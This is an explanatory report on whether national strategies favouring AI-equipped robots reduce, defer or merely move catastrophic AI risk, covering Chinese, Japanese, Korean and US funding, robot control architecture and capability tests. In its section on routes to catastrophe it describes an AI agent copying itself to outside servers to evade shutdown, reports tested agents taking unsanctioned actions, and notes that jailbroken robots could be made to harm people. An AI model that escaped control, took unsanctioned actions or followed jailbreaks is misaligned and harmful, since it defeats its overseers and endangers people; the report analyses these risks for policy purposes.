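# Does a National Strategy of AI-Equipped Robots Reduce or Defer Catastrophic AI Risk?

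## The two strategies and what counts as less risk

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for which kinds of artificial intelligence its country should build, buy and fund. Some governments follow a *product-embedded strategy*, putting most of their effort into robots, vehicles and machines that do particular jobs. In other countries the government, or more often the companies based there, follows a *general-model strategy* and concentrates on building *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, in large data centres. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that most frontier models are built in the United States and China. Much of the worry about an AI catastrophe concerns these models, so the question is whether a country that chooses robots instead makes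 a catastrophe less likely, only delays it, or leaves the risk unchanged.

For many governments, the choice of strategy is partly forced. Schwab and colleagues use the name "AI middle powers" for jurisdictions that influence how the world uses AI but host no frontier developer. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but with too little computing power to count as frontier developers. Japan has strengths in safety and quality but much less money for models and chips than the United States and China. In *Challenges in the Societal Implementation of Physical AI* (2026), the Daiwa Institute of Research doubts that Japan can realistically compete with them on scale, and calls the government's focus on industrial data and manufacturing sound. Physical AI, also called *embodied AI*, is AI that senses and acts in the physical world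 through a machine. Industry observers see it as South Korea's chance to compete after falling behind in language models, the trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported. China does have frontier developers, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the country's emphasis on efficiency, adoption and physical machines partly to American export controls on chips and more limited finances, and partly to deliberate policy.

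Some people who follow the US-China competition were reassured that China seemed to want AI for economic growth and to care little about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks). Zilan Qian describes this "thank god" instinct in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Some thought the United States would have time to press its lead, and others thought safety research would have time to catch up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was pursuing adoption rather than racing to AGI, which left far more room for cooperation on risk than Washington assumed. Qian thinks the reassuring view is getting harder to sustain, since China's five-year plan of March 2026 refers to exploring paths to AGI and treats AGI as separate from large general-purpose models.

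### Models, training and inference

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and nearly all models today have learned how to do this from data. This learning is called *training*. It repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model so that the model makes fewer mistakes on examples (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). *Inference* is the use of the trained model. The first stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure *training compute* by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP), and California's law on frontier AI applies to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> of them.

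A *foundation model* is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. A *robot foundation model* is trained on broad data to control machines, and developers then train it further for a particular machine or job. If it turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, it is a *vision-language-action model*. Training and inference can happen in different places. A robot may do all its inference on a chip in its own body, with no network connection, and still depend on a model trained in a data centre on another continent.

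### Two pure types

People who argue about the two strategies usually compare idealised versions, which differ on four features. One is *autonomy*, the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction or approval.

| Feature | Product-embedded strategy | General-model strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Each system does one job, or a few similar ones | One model does many unrelated tasks |
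| Autonomy | The machine acts alone only within a set task and place | The system plans and carries out long chains of action towards a goal |
| Concentration of computing power | Many small processors, spread across machines | A few very large data centres |
| Speed of change | Factories, hardware and physical testing set the pace | Software research sets the pace, and one update can reach every user |

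Andrew Stokols draws a similar contrast in *China's Diverging AI Path*. He describes the United States as focused on abstract intelligence in the cloud, and China as tying AI tightly to machines and infrastructure. American spending fits the right-hand column. Brookings puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for a single year.

But the four features don't always occur together. One of Stokols's own examples is the City Brain that Hangzhou and Alibaba set up in 2016, in which cameras across the city feed a cloud system that adjusts the traffic lights. Its computing was centralized, but its first task was very narrow. Robots also differ. *Japan's manufacturing sector and the race for physical AI* (Makoto Shiono, Institute of Geoeconomics) separates conventional industrial robots, which repeat predefined movements in controlled settings, from physical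 AI, which is meant to handle unfamiliar settings. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places embodied AI where classical robotics overlaps with agentic AI, meaning software that pursues goals with some independence. A country that buys welding arms therefore fits the left-hand column well, while one that funds general-purpose humanoids is aiming at the right-hand column on generality and autonomy, whatever it calls its strategy. But MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China, found in April 2026 that Chinese humanoids mostly did limited tasks in trials at particular sites and were still far from full autonomy.

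No large country follows only one of the two strategies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea to officially launch 'two-track' strategy to develop text-based, physical AI models* describes South Korea's plan to close the gap in language models while building physical AI models, after the country secured 260,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. China's five-year plan promotes both general-purpose and industry-specific models, and Japan has earmarked about $2.5 billion of an $8 billion AI budget for robots, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World*. The United States has language model developers as well as companies building physical AI, such as Waymo and Tesla.

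The two strategies overlap in purpose as well as in budgets, because some people fund robots in order to reach general intelligence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), replying to two American op-eds, agreed that China leads in spreading AI through its society but argued that China had by no means played down AGI. In a separate paper, CSET examined how leading Chinese scientists treat embodiment as a remedy for the limits of large statistical models. The pure strategies are therefore best treated as two ends of a scale, and the practical question is how risk changes when a country shifts some of its money and talent from one end towards the other.

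### Catastrophe and the routes to it

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The severity threshold for a catastrophe is a matter of convention. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident. *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the three kinds of incident that qualify: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; and the model's escape from the control of its developer or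 user.

That definition suits a law about frontier developers but would bias a comparison of national strategies. It would exclude a robot fleet that killed a thousand people if no frontier model were involved, so the product-embedded strategy would look safe by definition. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up over decades. A fair comparison has to count any harm of at least this size to which AI contributes, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of people's say over their future, and put most of the weight on the worst outcomes. Everyday accidents are separate from catastrophic risk. Perlo and colleagues cite reports of more industrial injuries after AI-controlled robots arrived, and a country could well see more of those injuries while its catastrophic risk fell.

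The careers charity behind 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* includes these four routes in its list of dangers:

- Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. An AI agent copies itself to outside servers, for example, and carries on after its developer has ordered a shutdown.
- Deliberate misuse. A small group releases an engineered virus that it could not have made without a model's expert help.
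- Extreme concentration of power. A ruler whose robots have replaced soldiers and police abolishes elections, and there is nobody left whose refusal to obey would matter.
- Gradual loss of human influence. Companies, courts and ministries hand over one decision after another because AI is cheaper, until voters and workers can no longer steer any of them.

Loss of control is the risk analysed in the most detail. Bengio and colleagues say it would require three things together: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Switching to robots could lower capability if the robots stay simple, but it could also increase opportunity, because the robots work in warehouses, hospitals and power stations. Early warnings have so far come from general models. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the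 UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

The reassuring view is weakest on gradual loss of influence, because this route needs no dramatic advance in capability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental AI development could cause an existential catastrophe through current trends and ordinary incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios, pointing out that they assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. The routes also overlap. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* counts gradual disempowerment, alongside deliberate power grabs, among the processes that could leave a few people with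 extreme power.

### Reducing, deferring and moving risk

Suppose a country closes its largest AI laboratory and spends the money on warehouse robots. It has *reduced* risk if the total chance of catastrophe, across all countries and all future years, is lower than it would otherwise have been. It has *deferred* risk if the same models arrive five years later, controlled by the same sort of people and no better understood. The delay has some value, but people face the same danger when it ends.

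Risk can also *move*. If the laboratory's engineers take jobs with a competitor abroad, the danger moves to another country. The first country's citizens may be no safer, because, as Schwab and colleagues stress, the risks of general-purpose models are global. If the robots give unusual power to whoever commands them, some of the danger moves from loss of control to concentration of power.

Deferring risk can also reduce it, but only if somebody uses the time. People with the safety version of the "thank god" instinct hoped that the *hazard rate*, the chance of catastrophe in each year of advanced AI, would be lower once researchers had learned more. Delay can also backfire. Qian quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who was relieved that China seemed uninterested in AGI but worried that it might change its mind late, because "the later you are to a thing, the higher the cost".

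### The reassuring argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for thinking robots safer than frontier models needs four premises:

1. The systems stay narrow.
2. They need little concentrated computing power.
3. They improve gradually.
4. Their failures stay local.

If all four premises hold, the machines are too narrow to design a virus or outwit their overseers, and no small group owns the giant data centres it would need to dominate everyone else. Gradual improvement gives people time to notice and fix problems, and failures stay local, which limits the damage. But the premises concern only one country's machines, so at most they could establish that this country adds less danger than it might have. They don't cover how laboratories elsewhere respond.

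Narrowness matters most. Schwab and colleagues say that narrow, task-specific systems do not pose the risks of weapons uplift, offensive cyber capability or resistance to shutdown, and the engineer Eric Drexler and the physicist Anthony Aguirre have each based broader proposals for safe AI on similar limits. But modern robots may not count as narrow. Bengio and colleagues use "narrow AI" only for systems that do one specific task or a few very similar ones, and they classify robot models such as Gemini Robotics and OpenVLA as general-purpose AI.

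A representative of the Korean startup Maum AI told DIGITIMES that physical AI "operates independently of networks or cloud computing". That is a fair description of inference on many machines, but it doesn't cover training. Shiono argues that Japan's shortage of computing resources, risk capital and researchers hampers it in physical AI just as in the rest of AI, which suggests that physical AI also needs substantial amounts of them.

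The evidence for gradual improvement is mixed. Language models follow *scaling laws*, regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs, but Money Today (2026), a Korean business newspaper, reported that physical AI does not yet have such laws. Without them, robot developers cannot count on making progress simply by buying more chips, and nobody can reliably forecast when a method will suddenly start to work. Perlo and colleagues think vision-language-action models could bring robotics a "ChatGPT moment", with sharp jumps in capability and deployment.

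The claim that failures stay local comes from experience with older machines. A faulty welding arm damages whatever is within reach, but the arm in the next factory keeps working because it runs its own program. Robots that share a foundation model also share its faults. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which commercially available robots inherited language models' vulnerability to *jailbreaking*, the use of crafted instructions to get past a model's safeguards. An attacker could then direct the robots to detonate explosives or collide with people.

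## What governments with robotics strategies are funding

The premise that the systems stay narrow depends partly on what governments fund. It has a fair chance of holding in a country whose robotics strategy pays only for machines that do particular jobs. If the same ministries also fund general models, or robots meant to do almost any job, that funding alone is reason to doubt the premise. National plans, subsidy rules and calls for proposals are the best evidence of what governments are paying for, but officials don't always spend what they announce. Many funds also cover robots along with other kinds of AI, so outsiders often can't work out how much goes to each.

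### China's national plans

China is the usual example of a country that has chosen robots. Pavlo Zvenyhorodskyi and Scott Singer write in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots* (2025) that Washington and most of Silicon Valley are focusing on larger language models, while Beijing expects AI leadership to come from systems that operate autonomously in the physical world. Even as they describe it, China's approach is some way from the pure product-embedded strategy, in which machines act alone only within a set task and place.

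The broadest Chinese policy is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025 to spread AI through the whole economy. According to MERICS, robots are one of the "intelligent terminals" meant to help do this. Two other policies, Robot+ and a roadmap for AI in manufacturing, aim to set up pilot production lines for humanoids and double the number of robots per factory worker by 2030.

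General models were part of this policy from the start. In its 2023 guidelines on humanoid robots, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told the industry to be guided by breakthroughs in large models. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer think the release of DeepSeek's R1 language model in January 2025 also influenced the timing of the later push, probably by convincing the Communist Party that Chinese AI was mature enough to move into factories and services. The government listed embodied AI among its priorities that March. In July, Premier Li Qiang named language models and embodied AI together as fields where major breakthroughs were happening.

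China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, lists embodied AI as an industry of the future, along with quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and several others. In it, the government promises training environments for robots, faster commercialisation of humanoids, and models that combine a "large brain" with a "small brain". In Chinese robotics, the large brain interprets a situation and plans what to do, and the small brain controls movement. The government is therefore funding general reasoning for robots as well as better hardware.

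The plan also says the government will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to the translation that opens *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online forum discussion. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. But one forum participant pointed out that the Chinese phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may only mean "general-purpose" AI, which can do many kinds of task without matching people at most of them. Qian observes that the plan treats the phrase separately from large general-purpose models, which counts against this weaker reading because the drafters would have had little reason to name the same thing twice.

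In any translation, the clause is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages, and it has no budget or date. Another argument in the forum was that the clause still matters because the priorities in a five-year plan usually affect which provincial leaders are promoted. That would give officials a reason, absent from the 2017 document, to spend money on general AI.

China's support for general models is much clearer. In 2025, its industry ministry called for companies to develop a chip for training large models. The chip should, by 2027, reach at least 90% of the performance of the world's advanced training chips in half-precision arithmetic, a common format for AI calculations. The ministry also wanted a computing cluster that could run models with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Both are data-centre equipment, which a government would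 have little use for if it wanted only narrow machines.

### The 2026 training programme for humanoids

In June 2026 China's industry ministry and the commission that supervises the country's central state-owned companies launched a programme to put humanoids and other embodied AI into regular work by the end of the year. The ministry explained in China Electronics News' *Real-World Training Takes Humanoid Robots from "Usable" to "Good to Use"* (2026) that robots were starting to leave the laboratory, but that their models, bodies and ability to adapt to particular workplaces still fell short, as did the supply of data from real machines. Officials wanted the robots to move from "kung fu mode" to "work mode".

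China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, an English digest of the official notice, reports that the programme requires Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and seven provinces to choose at least 20 workplaces each as training sites, and each participating state-owned company to choose at least ten. At each site, the organisation that will use the robots forms a consortium with a robot maker or service provider, developers of models and parts, and researchers. They agree on measurable goals, adapt the workplace slightly, and collect data on the job. The user or an outside body then tests the robots' success rate, safety and cost. If the results are good, officials install the same system in similar workplaces. Participants had to hand in plans by 30 June and final reports by 30 November.

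Xinhua's *Real-World Training Begins as Humanoid Robots Speed Towards "Work Mode"* (2026) gives the programme's two headline targets as more than 100 valuable uses and the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand units. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) reported the second target as more than 10,000 humanoids actually at work. Xinhua's weaker version is closer to China Policy's summary of the notice. China had already made more than 10,000 humanoids in 2025, so production was not the main difficulty. Many of them went to training centres and research laboratories, and the ministry wanted robots doing paid work.

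Participants planned their sites with an official work-plan template. In its one worked example, a humanoid plugs test connectors into battery packs at the end of a production line, a job that exposes human workers to several hundred volts. The robot has to recognise different plugs and sockets at least 98% of the time, place each connector to within half a millimetre, finish each operation within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. The example factory installs ten robots. If all 200 or more sites in the ten regions were that size, they would use about 2,000 humanoids, so putting 10,000 to work would take much larger sites or many repeat orders.

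A robot that only plugs in battery testers has a very narrow job and fits the first premise. But the battery factory also supplies training data, and the government is funding such jobs partly to make robots less narrow. According to Xinhua, the programme is meant to make the robots' large-brain and small-brain models more adaptable, and participants are to share data in a controlled way. The ministry wants skills and models that other regions and industries can reuse.

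China may get less general robot ability for its money than it hopes. The *Research Report on Embodied AI Training Grounds* (2026), from CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, calls the lack of good real-world data the main obstacle to embodied AI. Developers across China have rushed to build training grounds, but many of these repeat the same tasks, produce limited data and share too little of it. They also still lack a sustainable way to pay for themselves.

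The programme also includes some safety work. The notice calls for collision detection, force limits, emergency braking and "black box" functions, as well as a system for tracking each robot's identity throughout its life. These measures deal mainly with accidents around a single machine and would do less about a fault in a model that thousands of robots share. MERICS finds that embodied AI capabilities in China are advancing vastly faster than safety research.

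### Who pays in China

China's national venture capital fund and three regional funds are to invest one trillion yuan (about €120 billion) over 20 years, the largest sum that MERICS reports. That averages 50 billion yuan a year, divided between robotics and other emerging technologies. Local governments provide much of the more specific support. Some pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or offer discounts to buyers of humanoid robots.

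China's central government encourages provinces and cities to experiment, and expects to copy the successes nationally. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe a rough division of labour. The city of Beijing concentrates on chips and has a 15-year, 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) fund for AI and robotics. Shanghai concentrates on components, and its embodied AI fund raised 560 million yuan in its first round. Guangdong and Zhejiang favour complete humanoids, while Hubei works on smart vehicles with the local carmaker Dongfeng. Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) reported in February that state-owned companies had also formed a consortium with private firms and universities.

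Local plans mix narrow and general aims, much like the national ones. The city of Beijing wants more than 10,000 mass-produced units and at least 100 large-scale uses by 2027, according to China Electronics News' *Policy Helps Robots into the Fast Lane*, but it also wants breakthroughs in the large-brain and small-brain models. In Shanghai, the Minhang District Economic Commission's *Measures to Promote Innovation in the Embodied AI Industry* (2026) offers robot companies up to 30% of the cost of developing a component, capped at 30 million yuan. It also refunds up to 30% of what a company spends on computing power for major advances in embodied AI. One stated reason for the refund is to make training large models cheaper.

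A district that subsidises robots is therefore also paying for model training, though the amounts are modest. The computing subsidy is capped at 5 million yuan a year, which a company reaches once it has spent about 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million). That spending is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one, but far too little to train a leading general model.

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer doubt that the local approach will be efficient. Without detailed central guidance, provinces may duplicate each other's work, and many are already deep in debt from earlier investment drives. The obvious precedent is electric vehicles, where competition between provinces wasted a great deal of money and left too many factories, but also produced companies that now lead the world. MERICS counts around 150 Chinese makers of humanoids, and an official of China's main planning agency has warned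 publicly that a crowded market could lead to overcapacity and less money for research.

### Why most Chinese robots are still narrow

Most robots in Chinese factories today are fixed machines that do one task, such as assembly or sorting. Robots are narrow mostly because general ones are hard to build and too expensive. The Chinese government's plans and subsidies suggest that it doesn't intend robots to stay narrow.

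MERICS puts the price of an average Chinese industrial humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The brokerage Guotai Securities calculates that one would be worth buying for a factory at 160,000 yuan, the cost of employing a worker for two years. The price therefore has to fall by roughly half to two-thirds, and even that assumes a robot can replace a worker. The founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. They have trouble with fine work such as assembling cables and inserting small parts.

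China also depends on foreign suppliers for much of the software, many of the chips, and high-end components such as the screws that control precise movements. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer include force sensors as well. They write that Chinese developers often struggle to get data from the country's many factories, and that some industry leaders want the government to open up datasets held by state bodies.

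The company Galbot, for example, aims for reliable, fully autonomous robots, but its G1 robot relies on separate models for grasping, navigation and work in shops. MERICS takes this as a sign of how difficult full autonomy is, and adds that Chinese teams still lack generalist foundation models for robots.

The robots are narrow because their hands are clumsy and data is missing, so their narrowness protects against catastrophic risk only until engineers solve those problems, which China is paying them to do. A legal limit on what robots may do would stay in place as the technology improved, until the government repealed it. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer report that most Chinese experts and industry leaders expect steady progress over the next five to ten years towards systems that can do physical work across the real economy. It could take much longer, since robots may never match people's dexterity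 as cheaply as the plans assume.

### Japan

Japan describes its choice more openly than China does. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, July 2026) names physical AI and *vertical AI* as the country's "winning strategy". It defines vertical AI as a system for a single field that combines data, models and applications and draws on the unwritten knowledge of people who work in that field. Examples include shipbuilding and the materials industry. The government expects vertical AI to spread first and to gather data that physical AI can use later.

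Japan's purposes are close to those of a pure product-embedded strategy, since the government wants AI to relieve labour shortages in factories, farms, hospitals and local offices. Its revised robotics strategy aims for 10 million robots in 18 sectors by 2040.

The government is nevertheless funding general models to serve these narrow purposes. Under its Basic Plan, Japan is to develop foundation models for physical AI at home, and the economy ministry is also to promote multimodal foundation models, which handle text, images, sound and video together. Noetra, a publicly backed company, is to build a large domestic model for robots with up to one trillion yen over five years. The government also plans more data centres, a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer and research on advanced AI chips. Vertical AI isn't necessarily narrow, because a system for shipyards can run on the same general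 model as a system for hospitals, with different data and software around it.

One trillion yen is a large budget for a robot model, though small compared with spending on frontier AI. At recent exchange rates, it is between $6 billion and $7 billion over five years, about 1% of what Brookings expects four American companies to spend on AI in a single year. Noetra could produce a capable general controller for robots on that budget, but it is much less likely to produce a model that competes with those of the leading American companies in every area. The Daiwa Institute's doubts about Japan's ability to match those companies on scale still seem right.

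Japan's strategy departs further from the pure type on autonomy. The government puts agentic AI at the core of its AI deployment. It wants agents deeply integrated into manufacturing, services and infrastructure, and it will promote AI in policing and defence. So a Japanese system may work in only one industry and still make many decisions without a person approving each one. The government lists autonomous cyberattacks and large-scale failures, in which one malfunction sets off another, among the risks, and it plans to strengthen the national AI Safety Institute so that the institute can evaluate frontier models.

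Japan's plan also calls for using highly capable frontier AI to search critical government systems for security flaws, and for cooperating with foreign agencies and developers. Japan has no frontier developer of its own, so most of these models will have to come from abroad. A country can thus fund robots and still buy the general models that cause most of the worry from others. The plan's measures for developing AI do not include building general intelligence as a goal. The stated reason for domestic models is "AI sovereignty", by which the government means being able to choose and run trustworthy AI without depending too much on one country or company.

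### South Korea and the United States

South Korea has a robotics strategy but has not committed to staying out of general AI. Unlike a pure robotics strategy, its two-track plan deliberately covers both language models and robots, and the physical AI strategy the government issued in July 2026 leaves the language track in place. The country's 260,000 Nvidia chips would be enough for a serious attempt at a leading general model if their owners pooled them, which they would have little reason to do for welding arms.

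By contrast, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer found in late 2025 that most American interest in embodied AI seemed confined to private companies. Tesla was investing heavily in its Optimus humanoid and autonomous vehicles, and Figure AI, which makes general-purpose humanoids, had raised large sums from investors. The frontier laboratories that define the general-model strategy are private too. American national strategy therefore consists mainly of what companies and their investors choose to do, with the government helping or hindering them.

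A comparison of official budgets therefore may not show which countries will build the most capable robots. The United States could have a small federal robotics programme and still produce some of them, because Tesla and Figure AI don't need government direction to build humanoids. The US government's outlook still differs from Japan's. Trivium China describes the race to AGI through ever larger models as a driving force of American technology policy, and says policymakers in Washington are still arguing about whether Beijing is in the same race.

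### How far each country is from the pure types

Japan comes closest to the product-embedded type in its goals for AI, and China comes closest in the number of narrow jobs it is trying to give to robots. Neither is close in generality or autonomy, because both governments are funding broad models to control robots and want machines that decide more for themselves. China is further from the type than Japan because it also supports the chips and clusters for very large models, has frontier developers at home, and mentions general AI in its most important planning document. South Korea is near the middle of the scale, and the United States is near the general-model end, though its companies also build robots.

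So the first premise doesn't describe what these governments are buying, although it still describes most of the robots at work today. The countries differ in how much of their funding goes to narrow systems rather than general ones. A battery-testing robot funded in China or Japan is narrower than what a frontier laboratory in the United States builds, and the smaller robot models may never reach the capabilities that make frontier models dangerous. Whether they do depends partly on how much they draw on general models.

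| Country | Robot targets | Funding for general models | Stated attitude to general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Over 100 uses and capacity to deploy 10,000 robots by the end of 2026; twice as many robots per factory worker by 2030 | Public support for training chips and large clusters; local funds that cover both AI and robotics | Will "explore development paths", though translators dispute the meaning |
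| Japan | 10 million robots in 18 sectors by 2040 | Up to one trillion yen over five years for Noetra's robot model; support for multimodal models | Not a goal in the plan's measures for developing AI; the aim is sovereignty |
| South Korea | Physical AI as one of two national tracks | Language models as the other track; 260,000 Nvidia chips secured | Wants to close the gap in language models |
| United States | Mostly left to companies such as Tesla and Figure AI | Mostly private, with $650 billion of AI spending announced by four companies for one year | The race to AGI drives much of technology policy |

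## How robots are controlled and what they take from general models

Many modern humanoid robot designs use three layers of software to turn an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into movement. A *planner*, a model that handles both language and images, breaks the instruction into steps: walk to the table, pick up the cup, carry it to the sink and let go. A *vision-language-action model* takes one step at a time and uses the robot's camera images to work out how the arms and hands should move. A *motor controller* then drives the joints and keeps the robot balanced.

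The motor controller has the least time to react. Controllers in humanoids read sensors and send commands to the joints hundreds to thousands of times a second, according to Amelia Michael's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank. These controllers have to run inside the robot, because it could fall over while waiting for a reply from a data centre.

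Vision-language-action models work more slowly. The first was Google's RT-2, in 2023. Its largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Some newer models are small enough to run on the robot.

The planner can be slower still, since it mainly has to act when a step ends or something goes wrong, so it can run in a data centre and reach the robot over the internet. But it can't take as long as a chatbot might over a hard question. Google engineers Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots must time their decisions to the speed of the physical world.

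Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, combines a planner with a separate vision-language-action model that moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that responds to the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf" by walking to a table, picking up the can and carrying it to the right shelf. The planner, which developers reach through Google's online services, can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A more efficient version of the action model runs on the robot itself where there is no internet connection. The main version controls the legs as well as the arms and hands, so the boundary between the layers varies from product to product.

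A scripted welding arm follows a path that an engineer programmed, without a planner or a vision-language-action model. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, describes one that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. According to the survey, the large majority of industrial robots now in use follow scripts like this or have a person operating them remotely. Factories have about five million industrial robots, according to Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026), and for decades each new job for a robot required a full engineering effort.

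### Why a single-task robot may contain a general model

The welding arm's program contains only the weld, whereas developers usually build a vision-language-action model from one that has already learned from text and images on the internet. That earlier model can recognise a cup and roughly describe what a sink is for. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work. Google used 130,000 such recordings for RT-2.

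A person often makes these recordings by operating the robot remotely, sometimes hundreds of times for one task, as the designer of a set of household tests explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He had expected that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. The American company Physical Intelligence got its robots to do both with cameras alone, though Rivière and Denain put the robots' average reliability across the tests at about 52%.

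A manufacturer that wants a robot for only one job may still benefit from broad training. The Toyota Research Institute took a broadly trained model, trained it further on the task in question, and compared it with specialist models that had each learned a single task from scratch. Rivière and Denain report that the broadly trained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks, across 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation.

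This weakens the premise that the systems stay narrow, because it gives a company with no interest in general intelligence a practical reason to put a general model in its machine. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks in the Epoch survey has done so. But the Toyota model still needed extra training for each task, so the comparison doesn't show that one robot can do every job without preparation. In a factory where nothing changes, a scripted arm will usually do better than either kind of learned model.

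There is also some evidence that robot models improve predictably with more data. In Sartor and Thompson (2024), *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, the method was to go through 327 papers and fit curves to every series of results that the papers reported for different amounts of data, model sizes or computing power. The basic curve for data is

L(D) = (A/D)<sup>α</sup>

where L is a measure of error, D is the amount of data, A is a constant and α determines how quickly the error falls. For language models, a well-known estimate of α is 0.076, which means that doubling the data removes about 5% of the error. For robots that each learned a single task, Lin and colleagues found values between 0.446 and 0.844 for the number of different objects and environments in the training data. At those values, each doubling removes between 27% and 44% of the shortfall in performance. The two figures measure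 different kinds of error, so they don't show that robotics is five or more times easier to improve.

The South Korean claim that physical AI lacks scaling laws therefore needs some qualification. Researchers have found scaling laws within particular experiments, but none that holds across robots and tasks. Many of Sartor and Thompson's curves rest on very few data points, sometimes only three, the minimum needed to fit the curve. Only one of the 327 papers varied computing power. The company Generalist AI later said its models also followed scaling laws, after training on more than 270,000 hours of real object handling. According to Activant Capital, Generalist AI's average success rate on tasks the company chose rose from 64% with its first model to 99% with its second.

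### What robots can do, task by task

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded the best available robot for each of 14 tasks. They counted only robots that could perceive their surroundings and act without human control.

| Stage reached in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |
| Limited pilots | Transporting a person through a large building; delivering food |
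| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots find it easier to move around than to handle objects. An error of ten centimetres does no harm when a robot is crossing a room, but it makes the robot miss a glass it is reaching for. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, though they can partly make up for this by working 20 hours a day.

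The main obstacle is *transfer*, the ability to cope with objects, places and tasks that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence has shown some transfer with robots that could tidy bedrooms in new homes after training on data from about 104 others. Most other demonstrations took place in a single setting. The Chinese battery maker CATL, for example, claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids doing a battery-connector job like the one in China's official template. Skill with one kind of plug may not carry over to another, and no robot had attempted the full job of connecting the cables inside a computer case, where space is tight and the view is poor.

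In November, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, an improved vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable so far. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. According to ifeng Tech's *DeepMind Releases Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous baseline, depending on the task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. Humanoids also used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where they picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robots succeeded 96% of the time.

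The 96% success rate in the Mercedes trial is impressive for a humanoid, but it still means one failure in 25. Warehouse picking robots were already above 99% in February, according to roboticists interviewed for the Epoch survey. Google DeepMind also hasn't disclosed how many attempts the 96% is based on or how long each one took. The trial therefore suggests that a humanoid is getting close to doing a job that simpler machines can already do, but it provides little evidence about transfer.

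A test of general models the same month had a more surprising result. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave frontier language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in rooms with new layouts, lighting and task details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

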